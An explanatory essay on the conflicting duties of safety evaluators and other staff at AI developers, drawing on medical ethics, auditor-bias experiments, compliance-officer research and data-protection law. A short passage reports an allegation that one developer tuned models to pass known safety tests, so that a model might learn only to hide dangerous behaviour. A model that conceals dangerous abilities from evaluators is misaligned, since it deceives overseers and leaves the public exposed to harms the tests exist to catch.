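# Divided loyalties of employees at AI developers: commercial management and published safety commitments

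## What are divided loyalties, and who at an AI developer has them?

A person has divided loyalties, or dual loyalty, when their duty to an employer can conflict with a duty to someone or something else. At companies that build advanced AI models, this mainly affects staff who test the models for dangers, try to make them safer or report on their risks. They answer to managers who must ship products and raise money, but they also work under the company's public safety commitments.

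Suppose an evaluator, an employee who tests new models for dangerous abilities, finds ten days before a launch that a model gives a novice real help with one step in making a biological weapon. The company has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Under that framework, a result like hers requires the company to delay the launch until it has stronger safeguards. Her manager, who has promised customers the launch date, asks whether the test was too easy and whether a second run might produce a lower score. Her position is hard partly because these are fair questions. Such tests are noisy, so she cannot tell from the questions alone whether he wants a more accurate result or one that lets the launch go ahead.

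### The idea in medicine

The term comes from medical ethics. The standard treatment is Physicians for Human Rights' *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (2002), proposed guidelines that the American organisation wrote with the University of Cape Town. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had documented health workers who stayed silent about torture under apartheid, and the working group wanted rules for anyone in a similar position. It defined dual loyalty as a clash between a clinician's professional duties to a patient and obligations, "express or implied, real or perceived", to a third party such as an employer, an insurer or the state. On its website, Physicians for Human Rights now speaks of a "potential conflict", which is useful because it includes people in that position before anything has gone wrong.

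Prison doctors are the usual first example of divided loyalties. They treat inmates inside an institution whose main concern is security. A prison governor may want a doctor to certify that a prisoner is fit for solitary confinement, a practice the working group ruled out. Most of the pressure is more routine. *Burn Care in Prisons* (2026) cites hints in the medical literature that escort staffing and security concerns affected whether and when burned prisoners had surgery.

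Military doctors owe loyalty to their patients and, as officers, to the military. In battle, a commander may order them to treat the lightly wounded first, so that more soldiers return to the fight, while the worst injured wait and may die. But *Whose side are you on?*, an article on military medical staff, stresses that the two loyalties require the same thing for most of a military doctor's career. "What's good for the patient is good for the military", one military physician told members of the 2002 working group.

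The AI evaluator's position is most like that of the company doctor. An employer pays this doctor to examine workers and measure hazards, and may press the doctor to leave out of a report anything that could create legal or financial liability. Companies often cite commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold information. Physicians for Human Rights rejected this reason where health is at stake, and advised occupational doctors to make sure, before problems arise, that health considerations override the secrecy clauses in their contracts.

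The working group accepted that a doctor may sometimes put other interests ahead of the patient's, for example by assessing a disability claim and reporting against the claimant, or by breaking a confidence to stop an infection spreading. It asked that the balancing of these interests be fair, open and consistent with the patient's human rights.

### Two neighbouring ideas

Role conflict is a broader notion from organisational psychology, in which people face incompatible expectations at work. *An overview of role stress theory and recent research advances* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four forms, following Robert Kahn and his co-authors, who introduced the theory in 1964. One superior may make contradictory demands, or several superiors may make demands that clash. A person's different roles, such as work and family, may conflict. Or the job may be at odds with the person's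 own values or abilities. Our evaluator would have a role conflict if the launch manager wanted her tests finished by Friday and the head of testing wanted the full set, which takes two weeks. Both of them speak for the same employer, and somebody above them can settle the matter. In a case of dual loyalty, nobody inside the company has the authority to release her from her obligations to people outside it.

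A conflict of interest, by contrast, involves a primary and a secondary interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) describe it as circumstances in which the secondary interest, such as money, advancement or a favour to a friend, might unduly influence judgement about the primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The evaluator has a conflict of interest if she owns shares that will gain value if a launch is on time, even if she never thinks about them, because the term describes her situation and not her motives. The secondary interest may be legitimate, but it ought to come second, and everyone can say so in advance.

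The National Academies call a clash between two real duties a conflict of obligation. Their example is a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease, where keeping the patient's confidence may mean letting someone else fall ill. The difference between this and a conflict of interest matters for remedies. If an evaluator at an AI developer sells her shares in the company, her conflict of interest shrinks or disappears, but her dual loyalty remains because she still works for the company and the model can still hurt people. One employee may well have both problems at once, and then it is hard for her or anyone watching to tell which is influencing her.

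### Professionals on a salary

Lawyers and doctors developed their codes of ethics when most of them worked alone or in small partnerships. Many now work for large organisations. Sampford and Breakey write in *Employed Professionals*, a short summary for Australia's Professional Standards Councils, that salaried professionals keep their obligations to the public, the client and the profession, and take on new ones towards their employer's goals and legitimate authority.

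In *Employed Professionals' Ethical Responsibilities in Public Service and Private Enterprise*, Breakey and Sampford (2017) rank a professional's duties to the public good first, to the client second and to the profession third. Professionals may pursue their own interests only within the limits these duties set. When the employer is also the client, as it is for a company's in-house lawyer, Breakey and Sampford see less danger that the professional will exploit someone vulnerable and more that professional and employer will collude against the public. An AI evaluator is in the same position as the in-house lawyer, because the company that pays for her test also receives the result and decides what to do about it.

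One of their cases is the run-up to NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo. Government lawyers had advised Robin Cook, the British Foreign Secretary, that the war would be illegal. Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, told him to "get new lawyers", and on Breakey and Sampford's account the government soon did. No court was likely to rule on the question, so only a lawyer's refusal to misstate the law could keep the government from getting the advice it wanted.

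Breakey and Sampford call a situation a dilemma only when there are serious moral reasons on both sides. When the right answer is clear but something such as money, pressure or fear pulls the other way, they call it a temptation. Someone who thinks the government should never have considered the war would say that the lawyer faced only a temptation, while someone who thinks the war prevented atrocities would say it was a dilemma. The evaluator could be in either position. If her result is solid and the threshold is clear, her manager's request to soften the number is a temptation, however polite it is. If the result is borderline and the new model would also replace an older one with worse safeguards, she faces a dilemma.

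One proposed solution is to give the professional's code priority within the activity that defines the profession. For example, the owners of a construction company may not instruct its engineers to approve a structure for corporate reasons. In executive decisions outside that activity, the code is one consideration among several, alongside investors' interests and employees' welfare. Applied to an AI developer, this would let executives decide on the launch but require them to accept the evaluator's test result as she found it.

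### Safety frameworks and the ordinary duties of an employee

The executives, though, have limited their own freedom by publishing a framework, which Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. In such a document, the company promises specific protections on a model's use and against its theft if the model reaches a given capability. On a Transparency Hub page last updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists thresholds for the production of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems (those whose aims depart from what their developers intended) in high-stakes settings, and for automated research in key fields, including AI development. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and describes the policy as voluntary. In December 2025 it added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements, including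 those of SB 53, a California statute on advanced AI. An evaluator at Anthropic works under both documents, which cover some of the same subjects.

She also works under an employment contract. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, employees must generally follow lawful and reasonable instructions, serve their employer in good faith, and protect its confidential information. Details vary by place and contract, and the duty to protect trade secrets usually continues after the job ends. Test results for an unreleased model are confidential by almost any definition, so the evaluator cannot simply send them to a journalist or a friend at a university, although statutes protect some disclosures.

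These duties are narrower than people under pressure tend to assume. They do not require an employee to obey an order to break the law. They also give the evaluator no reason to hide a danger from her superiors, because an employee who learns something important to the employer's business should normally pass it on. When she reports an unwelcome result to her managers, she is doing what both loyalty and safety require.

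Breakey and Sampford go further, arguing that professionals owe loyalty only to an institution that respects their ethics. They know of no term in an employment contract that requires professionals to act against their professional obligations, and they expect that a court would interpret such a term narrowly or strike it out. But this protection depends on having professional obligations that a court would recognise.

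### What AI safety staff lack

Breakey and Sampford hold that a profession needs an organisation of its members that sets ethical and educational standards, substantially controls entry and has at least some power to enforce its rules. AI safety work has no such organisation. Developers can hire anyone to evaluate a model, and no professional body exists to strike off an evaluator who slants a result or to support one who refuses to. Computing societies publish codes of ethics, but researchers do not need to be members to get a job. Lawyers and accountants at a developer may belong to a profession in this sense, but their colleagues in testing and research generally do not.

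The evaluator also has no identified client like a doctor's patient, who can complain, refuse treatment or go elsewhere. Her work protects the public, including people who have never heard of the model and will not ask to see her notes.

An AI developer writes the safety framework its evaluators work under and can change it, whereas a hospital cannot change its doctors' professional code, which comes from outside the hospital.

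An episode from American military medicine suggests both the value and the limits of having a profession, which AI evaluators lack. *Advancing Medical Professionalism in US Military Detainee Treatment* recounts that medical associations responded to Defense Department directives on detainees by restating that physicians may not take part in individual interrogations. The American Medical Association also repeated that physicians must never force-feed a competent hunger striker. The Department declined to change its directives, but a military doctor who objected could still point to a rule that the Department had not written. Without such a professional rule, an AI evaluator who objects can cite the framework or her conscience, and a manager can look for another evaluator, much as Albright proposed looking for other lawyers.

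The gap also weakens part of the philosophical case for giving priority to professional ethics, which Breakey and Sampford rest on five grounds. One is a bargain in which society grants a profession privileges, often a monopoly, in return for ethical service. AI safety staff hold no monopoly, so they have made no such bargain. Another is honour among peers who share a standard, but the standard for AI safety work is still unsettled. Their appeal to ordinary morality holds up much better, because honesty and care for vulnerable people do not depend on a licence. So does their argument from roles, because a board or a regulator can rely on safety tests only if evaluators as a group report what they find. An evaluator's duty to report truthfully therefore looks secure, but these arguments give much less clear support for a further duty, such as refusing to work on a launch she thinks is unsafe.

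### Is serving the framework just serving the company?

A sceptic could argue that there is no conflict, because the company wrote the framework. An evaluator who delays a launch because of it would be doing what her employer asked, and the manager pressuring her would be the disloyal one.

This is often correct. A large company has many managers with their own targets, and its board may well prefer a late launch to a broken promise. If the people entitled to speak for the company still support the framework, the evaluator has a role conflict, and she can take it to whoever has authority over both sides. Anthropic's structure somewhat supports the sceptic's view. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects directors, and over time may elect a majority of them.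 Such a company can say with some plausibility that public safety is one of its own goals.

The argument fails when the top executives want the launch too. "The company" then means both the executives who give the instruction and the framework they published earlier, and the evaluator cannot obey both. Suppose the executives read her result and raise the threshold until the model falls below it, as they can with a voluntary policy. If she owed a duty only to the company, her conflict is gone, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Anyone who thinks she still has something to worry about must think she owed a duty to the people the model could harm, and that the framework only put that duty in writing.

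A developer can fairly reply that it never promised to keep its published framework unchanged. Anthropic describes its policy as designed to evolve with the understanding of risk, and better information may justify a higher threshold. This reply is strong when a company makes changes openly, with reasons, and before it knows which model will benefit. It is weak when a change allows one launch that would otherwise have been blocked, and it is no defence if the company tells the public that a model is below the threshold when its own evaluator has found otherwise. Where a statute requires a developer to follow its published framework, as SB 53 does for large developers, an order to ignore the framework is unlawful, and an employee's ordinary duty of obedience does not cover it.

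### Who is in this position

Evaluators have the clearest divided loyalties, because a launch can depend on their results. Alignment researchers, who study whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions and how to correct them when they don't, face this conflict less often. Their work tends to improve the product, so it often serves both the company's commercial goals and its safety commitments. The two conflict when a researcher finds a flaw that can't be fixed quickly, or wants to publish a result that would help other developers but embarrass her own.

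Policy staff help to draft the commitments and explain them to governments. Because they have given the company's word in person, it is more awkward for them than for a colleague on the testing team if the company later backs out. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, but every control they add slows somebody down.

Product engineers can also have divided loyalties, though this is easy to overlook because most of their work doesn't raise the issue. They build the filters and monitoring that a framework counts as safeguards, and an engineer may be the only person who knows that a filter was released unfinished. Physicians for Human Rights foresaw a similar problem in factories, where managers clean up before an inspection, and told company doctors not to help create a false impression of safety. Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting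 breaches of its policy is open to employees generally, not only safety staff.

Some executives have to judge both whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the company can afford the delay. The evaluator can at least report her result to someone more senior, but these executives have almost no one above them except the board. For doctors in asylum cases, the 2002 working group recommended splitting such roles, so that the doctor who treats a refugee does not also evaluate the refugee's claim. It admitted that this rarely happens, partly because so few doctors have the specialised knowledge. AI developers face a similar shortage, because many of the people who understand a new model well enough to judge it already work for the company that wants to sell it.

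## How do people experience conflicting duties at work, and what does the conflict do to their judgement?

Employees with conflicting duties may find the work draining, keep quiet about problems, or slant their judgement without noticing. Psychologists have studied these effects mostly among auditors, office workers and paid volunteers, and often through self-reports, so applying the results to safety staff at AI developers takes some guesswork.

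### Strain

Robert Kahn and his co-authors, who introduced the theory of role conflict in 1964, also wrote about role ambiguity, in which people cannot predict the consequences of what they do at work. In 1970 Rizzo, House and Lirtzman turned the two ideas into a questionnaire that most later researchers have used. QIC-WD's *Role Stress* (2022), a research summary for American child welfare agencies, describes the questionnaire's 14 statements. Eight measure role conflict, such as "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people". Six measure ambiguity, such as "I know what my responsibilities are", where agreement counts as low ambiguity. One of the conflict statements is about having to go against a rule or policy to carry out an assignment, and the evaluator from the previous section would agree with it if her manager wanted a launch that the framework forbids.

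Conflicting demands could harm people's work by taking up time and energy, as they cope with the demands and their own anxiety, and by narrowing their attention so that they miss information they need. But the measured link between role conflict and performance is weak. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) pooled 169 samples with 35,265 employees. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to −1 (a perfect inverse relationship), role conflict correlated with performance at between −0.08 and −0.12, whether the ratings came from employees, supervisors or a mixture of sources. A correlation of −0.1 means that differences in role conflict account for about 1% of the differences in performance. Role ambiguity had a stronger link, at −0.24 on the general measure.

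When Gilboa and colleagues controlled for ambiguity and overload, the link between role conflict and performance turned positive. Some of the harm to performance attributed to role conflict may therefore come from the confusion and overwork that tend to accompany it. People who face incompatible demands can also negotiate with the people making those demands, which is harder when nobody has said what the job is.

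The figures may understate the link between role conflict and poorer performance. The average correlation with general performance was −0.06 in studies that used the Rizzo questionnaire and −0.17 in studies that used other scales, and critics have long doubted whether the questionnaire separates conflict from ambiguity. For safety, a bigger problem is that these studies mostly measure performance by ratings and output such as sales, which don't show whether an evaluator reported a result honestly. A manager who is keen to launch might even rate an evaluator more highly for giving way to pressure.

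Role conflict is more strongly linked to how people feel about their jobs. The meta-analyses that QIC-WD summarises found that it was moderately associated with burnout among mental health professionals, intention to leave and lower job satisfaction, and modestly associated with actually leaving. *The mediating effects of job satisfaction and propensity to leave*, which combined 113 samples with more than 22,000 people, found that role stress was related to performance both directly and through satisfaction and the wish to leave. These findings are correlational, so they can't establish that conflict makes people leave. People who already want to leave may notice more conflict. If conflict does make people leave, a developer could lose the safety staff who take its commitments most seriously and keep those who care less about them.

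More written rules may not reduce role conflict. QIC-WD reports that employees in more formalised workplaces have less role ambiguity but no less role conflict. Likewise, the evaluator might learn from a detailed safety framework exactly what the company expects of her, and her manager could still ask for something else. Employees who get feedback and have a say in decisions tend to have less role ambiguity and less role conflict.

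### Silence

An employee who notices a problem has to decide whether to tell a superior. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about this decision, recruiting them from part-time MBA classes. They worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. About half generally felt comfortable speaking up, but 34 of the 40 recalled at least one important concern that they had felt unable to raise with their bosses.

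People most often kept silent about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Problems with how the organisation worked came next, at 35%, and 20% mentioned ethics or fairness. One man at a financial firm watched his employer push out a co-worker without explanation. He felt "it was a moral imperative to act, but in the end, I did nothing".

The employees gave these reasons, and most of them gave more than one:

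| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
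| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

Only three people in a group of 40 separate fear of a label from fear of retaliation, so the range of fears matters more than their order. Milliken and colleagues suggest how a label alone could do harm, though they had not tested the theory. Colleagues who think of someone as a complainer read her next question as more trouble, trust her less and leave her out of discussions. Without the information and cooperation she needs, her work suffers, which seems to confirm the label. An evaluator would be especially exposed to this because she depends on the product team for access to the model and for knowledge of how they built it, and she could become ineffective without being dismissed.

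Silence can also spread through a group. Of the 34 employees who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. Several had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. Executives may reasonably take such a team's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The interviews can't show how common silence is in general, because business students who volunteer for a study of speaking up may have more to say about it than most people. Elizabeth Morrison, one of the three interviewers, later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, and the results support some of the interview findings. NYU Stern's summary of the research, *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, reports that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. IEDP's summary, *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, adds that the effect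 was much smaller when employees thought their supervisor was open to hearing from them.

Strong identification with an organisation can make people more willing to speak up. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the classic explanation. When an organisation declines, a loyal member has a reason to stay and complain, while someone who cares little about it can just leave. Many people join an AI developer because they believe in its stated mission. An evaluator who joined for that reason may report a bad result sooner, to save the company from a mistake. But she may also believe that the world is better off if her company stays ahead of less careful rivals. Her loyalty then gives her a reason to hope the result is wrong, which could affect how she interprets it.

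### Bias that people do not notice

The fullest account of how this happens comes from auditing. American law requires companies with publicly traded shares to have outside auditors check their accounts, but the companies choose and pay the auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), written after the collapse, argues that auditors in such cases slant their conclusions as pressure gradually builds, while still believing they are objective, and that most are not corrupt. The paper calls this "moral seduction".

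Moore and colleagues use a four-year example to suggest how Andersen may have come to approve Enron's accounts. In the first year, an auditor lets a client use an accounting method at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly over the edge, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would mean admitting that last year's approval was a mistake. By the third, the auditor is approving accounts that clearly break the rules and hoping that the client will put things right before the next audit. In the fourth, the auditor and the client are together hiding what happened in earlier years. Moore and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and had not reconstructed it from Andersen's files.

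Several habits of mind would make each step easier. People look harder for faults in evidence they dislike than in evidence they welcome. They are more willing to approve somebody else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject what the client has written. When people must justify themselves to someone whose wishes they know, they tend to think of reasons to agree. They are also certain to lose something immediately if they speak up, but may never be penalised for going along.

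An evaluator could do the same thing with a noisy test. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the threshold, so each run has an even chance of scoring above it. If her team accepts every low score but repeats every test with a high score and keeps the second result, the model will score above the threshold a quarter of the time instead of half. Even if the team runs every test honestly and has a sensible reason for each repeat, checking only the unwelcome results biases the outcome.

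Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether working for one side is enough to shift a professional's judgement. They gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five invented cases in which the rules had no clear answer, though nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

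The effect is modest, but the experiment put only weak pressure on the auditors. No real client was waiting for an answer, and the auditors had reason to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

The second experiment put 112 paid volunteers in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if the estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They apparently believed what they had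 told their clients, or at least couldn't set it aside when they were paid to be accurate. The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped that the client would reward them with further business. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in private bias between these groups, which shows that people can become biased without a financial stake. But with 56 agents spread over six conditions, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of money, so the result doesn't show that share options are harmless. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat $9, and there was a similar gap between the two sides,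 whether the agents had chatted with their clients or never met them. In that experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

An evaluator who owned no shares in her company could therefore still lean towards its view, and her confidence in her result would be a weak safeguard. The comparison isn't exact, because the experimenters told the agents to take a side, whereas an evaluator's job is to look for danger. The experiments support only the general point that people absorb the perspective of those they work for. A safety evaluator works for her own team as well as the company, so she might even lean the other way if the team's budget and reputation depend on finding something alarming.

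Scholars disagreed about whether to reform auditing. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that studies conflicted on whether consulting fees bias auditors. A critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform and that the industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's.

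Unnoticed bias also can't explain everything that went wrong at Andersen. The firm's internal watchdog, the Professional Standards Group, made its own recommendations about the Enron account, but executives at the highest level overruled it. Whatever the auditors on the account had persuaded themselves of, those executives had heard a different view from inside the firm.

### People hired to uphold standards

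Many large companies employ ethics and compliance officers to see that staff follow the law and the company's ethical rules. Their job is closer to an AI evaluator's than an ordinary auditor's is, because the company whose conduct they check also employs them. Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues interviewed 40 of these officers for a 2014 paper. Diepenbrock (2017), in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*, describes how much effort the officers put into convincing colleagues that their job was worth having, which the researchers called "legitimacy work".

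Part of the difficulty is that nothing happens when compliance officers do well, which makes it hard for them to justify a budget. Some counted the staff they had trained or the calls to the ethics hotline, but more calls might mean that employees trust the hotline or that more of them are misbehaving. Some officers avoided the word "ethics" and spoke about integrity or business practices. An AI evaluator has a similar problem if she delays a launch and the company fixes the model, because her colleagues will remember the delay but never see the harm she prevented.

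*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among people whose job was to make AI products fairer and safer at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff. Many of the others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the study may have missed people with worse experiences as well as people with no complaints. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

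Most interviewees described friendly engineers who said they wanted to help. The trouble started when a recommendation from the ethics staff threatened a launch date. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch. One director outside the ethics team said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team.

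Targets made this worse, because companies judged product teams on revenue or numbers of users. A doctoral student who had interned at one company said his job was to find proof that restraining its product would lose the company less money than leaving it unrestrained. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong. Without it, the company kept pursuing engagement, so the burden of proof fell entirely on the people asking for caution. He also had three bosses in three months, a serious problem when influence depends on knowing the right people.

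The ethics staff adapted by learning to persuade. One woman rarely mentioned fairness or ethics and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. This works as long as the safety work also improves the product. It does not help an evaluator whose result means the launch must wait, and someone who gets used to raising only the problems that colleagues will accept may stop looking for the others.

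Some people suffered personally from the conflict. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left when he realised that if something went wrong near a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to blow the whistle without protection. He thought companies put this pressure on people too junior to make such decisions. Others said the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, who were often also the most committed to the work. One woman of colour felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening at the company, which fits the idea that commitment can lead people to raise concerns as well as to keep quiet.

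*It's about power*, a 2023 paper by Widder, Zhen and colleagues, examines software engineers' ethical concerns and what they feel they can do about them. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also lacked power, since they could advise a team but not stop it. When they recommended fairness tests, engineers asked what score was required, and there was often no answer. A safety framework with clear thresholds could help by setting the required score in advance. The evaluator would then have less need to persuade people, at least until someone disputed how she ran the test.

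### Early interviews at AI developers

Staff at AI developers raised some of the same worries in interviews for a March 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo (2024) described the results for TIME in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. One employee worried that their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their company lacked adequate means of containing a very powerful system, even though it expected to build one soon.

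These interviews describe conditions before SB 53 and before later revisions of the safety frameworks. Gladstone understandably did not name the employees or their companies, so outsiders cannot check the claims or tell how many colleagues agreed. Worried employees also had more reason to talk. The four companies did not immediately respond to TIME.

Someone the report described as having "direct knowledge" of one company's practices thought the company was gaming its safety tests. According to the report, staff who know the questions in advance can adjust a model until it passes, and the model may learn only to hide the dangerous behaviour. If the allegation was true, the company's conduct went well beyond the unconscious slanting that Moore and colleagues observed, although it could have begun with small adjustments that seemed justified at the time.

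Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of the people with concerns had thought about going public and expected that doing so would lose them their influence over later decisions. This is a better reason for silence than fear of a label, because an employee who stays may prevent something worse. It is also hard to test. An employee can use the same reasoning at the next launch, and after staying quiet several times to keep her influence, she would find it painful to admit that she never had much.

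## Which institutional designs protect employees who owe duties beyond their employer?

Other industries protect such employees by restricting who can punish them, giving them a route to the board, requiring them to report, changing who pays them, keeping their reports confidential or giving them a profession that will support them. Researchers have run a large randomised experiment on only one of these designs, a change in who chooses and pays the inspector, and the change worked well. For the others, the evidence is mostly interviews, surveys and individual cases.

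### Restricting who can punish

The closest existing model for an AI evaluator may be the data protection officer, who checks from the inside how an organisation handles personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities to have one, along with companies whose core business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale. Under Article 38, the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management, and the organisation must provide the resources and access the work requires. Britain kept Article 38 in its own *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). In the EU, breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

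If an evaluator had the protection that Article 38 of the GDPR gives data protection officers, she could refuse her manager's request to soften a result, and he could not cut her bonus for it. The manager could still launch the model, because data protection officers advise and monitor but have no veto. Article 38 also binds them to secrecy, although they may consult the regulator and are its point of contact inside the organisation.

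The ban covers only penalties for doing the job, so an employer can still dismiss an officer for some other reason, real or invented. German law narrows this gap by requiring an "important reason" for dismissing an officer whom the company had to appoint. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted this stricter rule in a case brought after Leistritz dismissed its officer in a reorganisation. JD Supra's *CJEU rules on dismissal of DPOs* explains that member states may add such protection. But Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz*, points out that the German rule does not cover outside contractors, whose position depends on their service contract.

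Requiring independence can also give an employer grounds for removing a data protection officer. At the chip maker X-FAB Dresden, the officer also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The company removed him because it considered the two posts incompatible, according to CMS's *CJEU issues landmark ruling on DPO dismissals and conflicts of interest*. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the CJEU held that a conflict exists if the officer's other job involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. It left the German courts to apply that test to the facts, and they later sided with the company. By the same test, an AI evaluator could not also decide on the launch.

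Many organisations do not fully follow the rules on data protection officers. Kowalski (2024), in *EDPB Coordinated Enforcement Action*, describes a year of investigations by 25 data protection authorities. About 14% of respondents said that their officer received instructions, and 17% that the officer took part in decisions about processing data, according to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*. Only 47% of the officers surveyed managed their own budget, and a manager who may not punish an officer can still give her too few staff. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinated the investigations, also listed insufficient resources and training among the problems (EDPB, 2024). Compliance may be worse than these results suggest, because organisations were reporting on themselves to authorities that could investigate them. Phil Lee, who runs the data protection firm Digiphile,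 noted this risk of bias in IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance*.

An AI developer could already put the terms of Article 38 into its evaluators' contracts. Without a law, though, the only people likely to enforce those terms would be the evaluators, at their own expense, and the executives whose power the terms restrict.

### Changing who hears the concern

A concern that passes through several managers may reach the board in a milder form, or not at all. In many companies the chief compliance officer, who runs the programme for keeping staff within the law, reports to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer; in others, the officer reports to the chief executive or the board. American sentencing guidelines encourage direct reporting to the board. They allow a convicted company a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme, but if senior executives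 took part in the crime, direct reporting to the board is one of the conditions for keeping that reduction.

The argument for separating the jobs of general counsel and head of ethics is that a general counsel has to defend the company and may hold back a damaging finding. *Organising for Ethics*, a discussion paper from Britain's Institute of Business Ethics, reports that many organisations value a direct line from the head of ethics to the board because information arrives unfiltered. The institute has also met heads of ethics who had essentially no relationship with senior executives. It found that 51% of companies in the FTSE 100, Britain's main share index, had a board committee with a wide ethical remit, but warns that a committee can give the rest of the board a false sense of security.

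The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), an article in a Harvard Law School magazine, draws on interviews with 70 general counsel and compliance officers at large American companies. It argues that separating compliance from the legal department can backfire. Companies often promote a deputy general counsel to run the new department, and the chief executive still listens to the general counsel. Several compliance officers also said people were afraid to talk to them because their conversations were not privileged, meaning a court could order the company to disclose them.

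Separating compliance from the legal department may even help a company keep more secrets. Courts protect requests for legal advice, and a compliance officer who works outside the legal department looks more like a client asking for advice than a colleague discussing business. The sample was small and not random, and the article offers these points as hypotheses. Its warning about influence fits the case of Arthur Andersen, whose executives overruled the firm's own watchdog.

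A legal mandate seems to strengthen the position of employees who owe duties beyond their employer. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, requires every law firm it oversees to appoint a compliance officer. The officer must take reasonable steps to keep the firm within the rules and report serious breaches to the regulator, and so can tell a partner that reporting is compulsory. In *Regulating Law Firms from the Inside*, Aulakh and Loughrey (2018) interviewed 24 people about the role, nearly all of them compliance officers. They found that the officers enforced the rules more firmly than general counsel and in-house lawyers had in earlier research, and attributed the difference to the mandate.

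But the regulator had set broad outcomes and left firms to work out how to meet them, and some officers used this vagueness to interpret their obligations narrowly for commercial reasons. Fourteen of the 24 officers were equity partners, who own a share of the firm. Ownership gave them standing with their colleagues, but also a financial interest in how they interpreted the obligations. An AI evaluator who holds shares but isn't senior would have the same conflict of interest and would lack that standing.

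The best result for this kind of regulation comes from New South Wales, Australia, which required law firms with non-lawyer owners to assess their own management systems against objectives set by the regulator. A director with duties like those of the English officers usually led the assessment. Client complaints fell by two thirds. Aulakh and Loughrey note that nobody has established exactly why, so the director's role may explain only part of the drop.

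The "three lines" model extends separate reporting to a whole company. Managers who run the business form the first line and own the risks they take. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which advises and challenges those managers. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks the other two and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020. NASA's technical authority is similar in that its chain of engineers is separate from project management.

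In this model, an AI developer's product team would be in the first line and its evaluators in the second. An internal auditor would check whether the company had run the tests and reported the results as its framework required, which would give the evaluators a witness. But the auditor would need to know enough about the tests to notice a slanted one, and would still work for the company.

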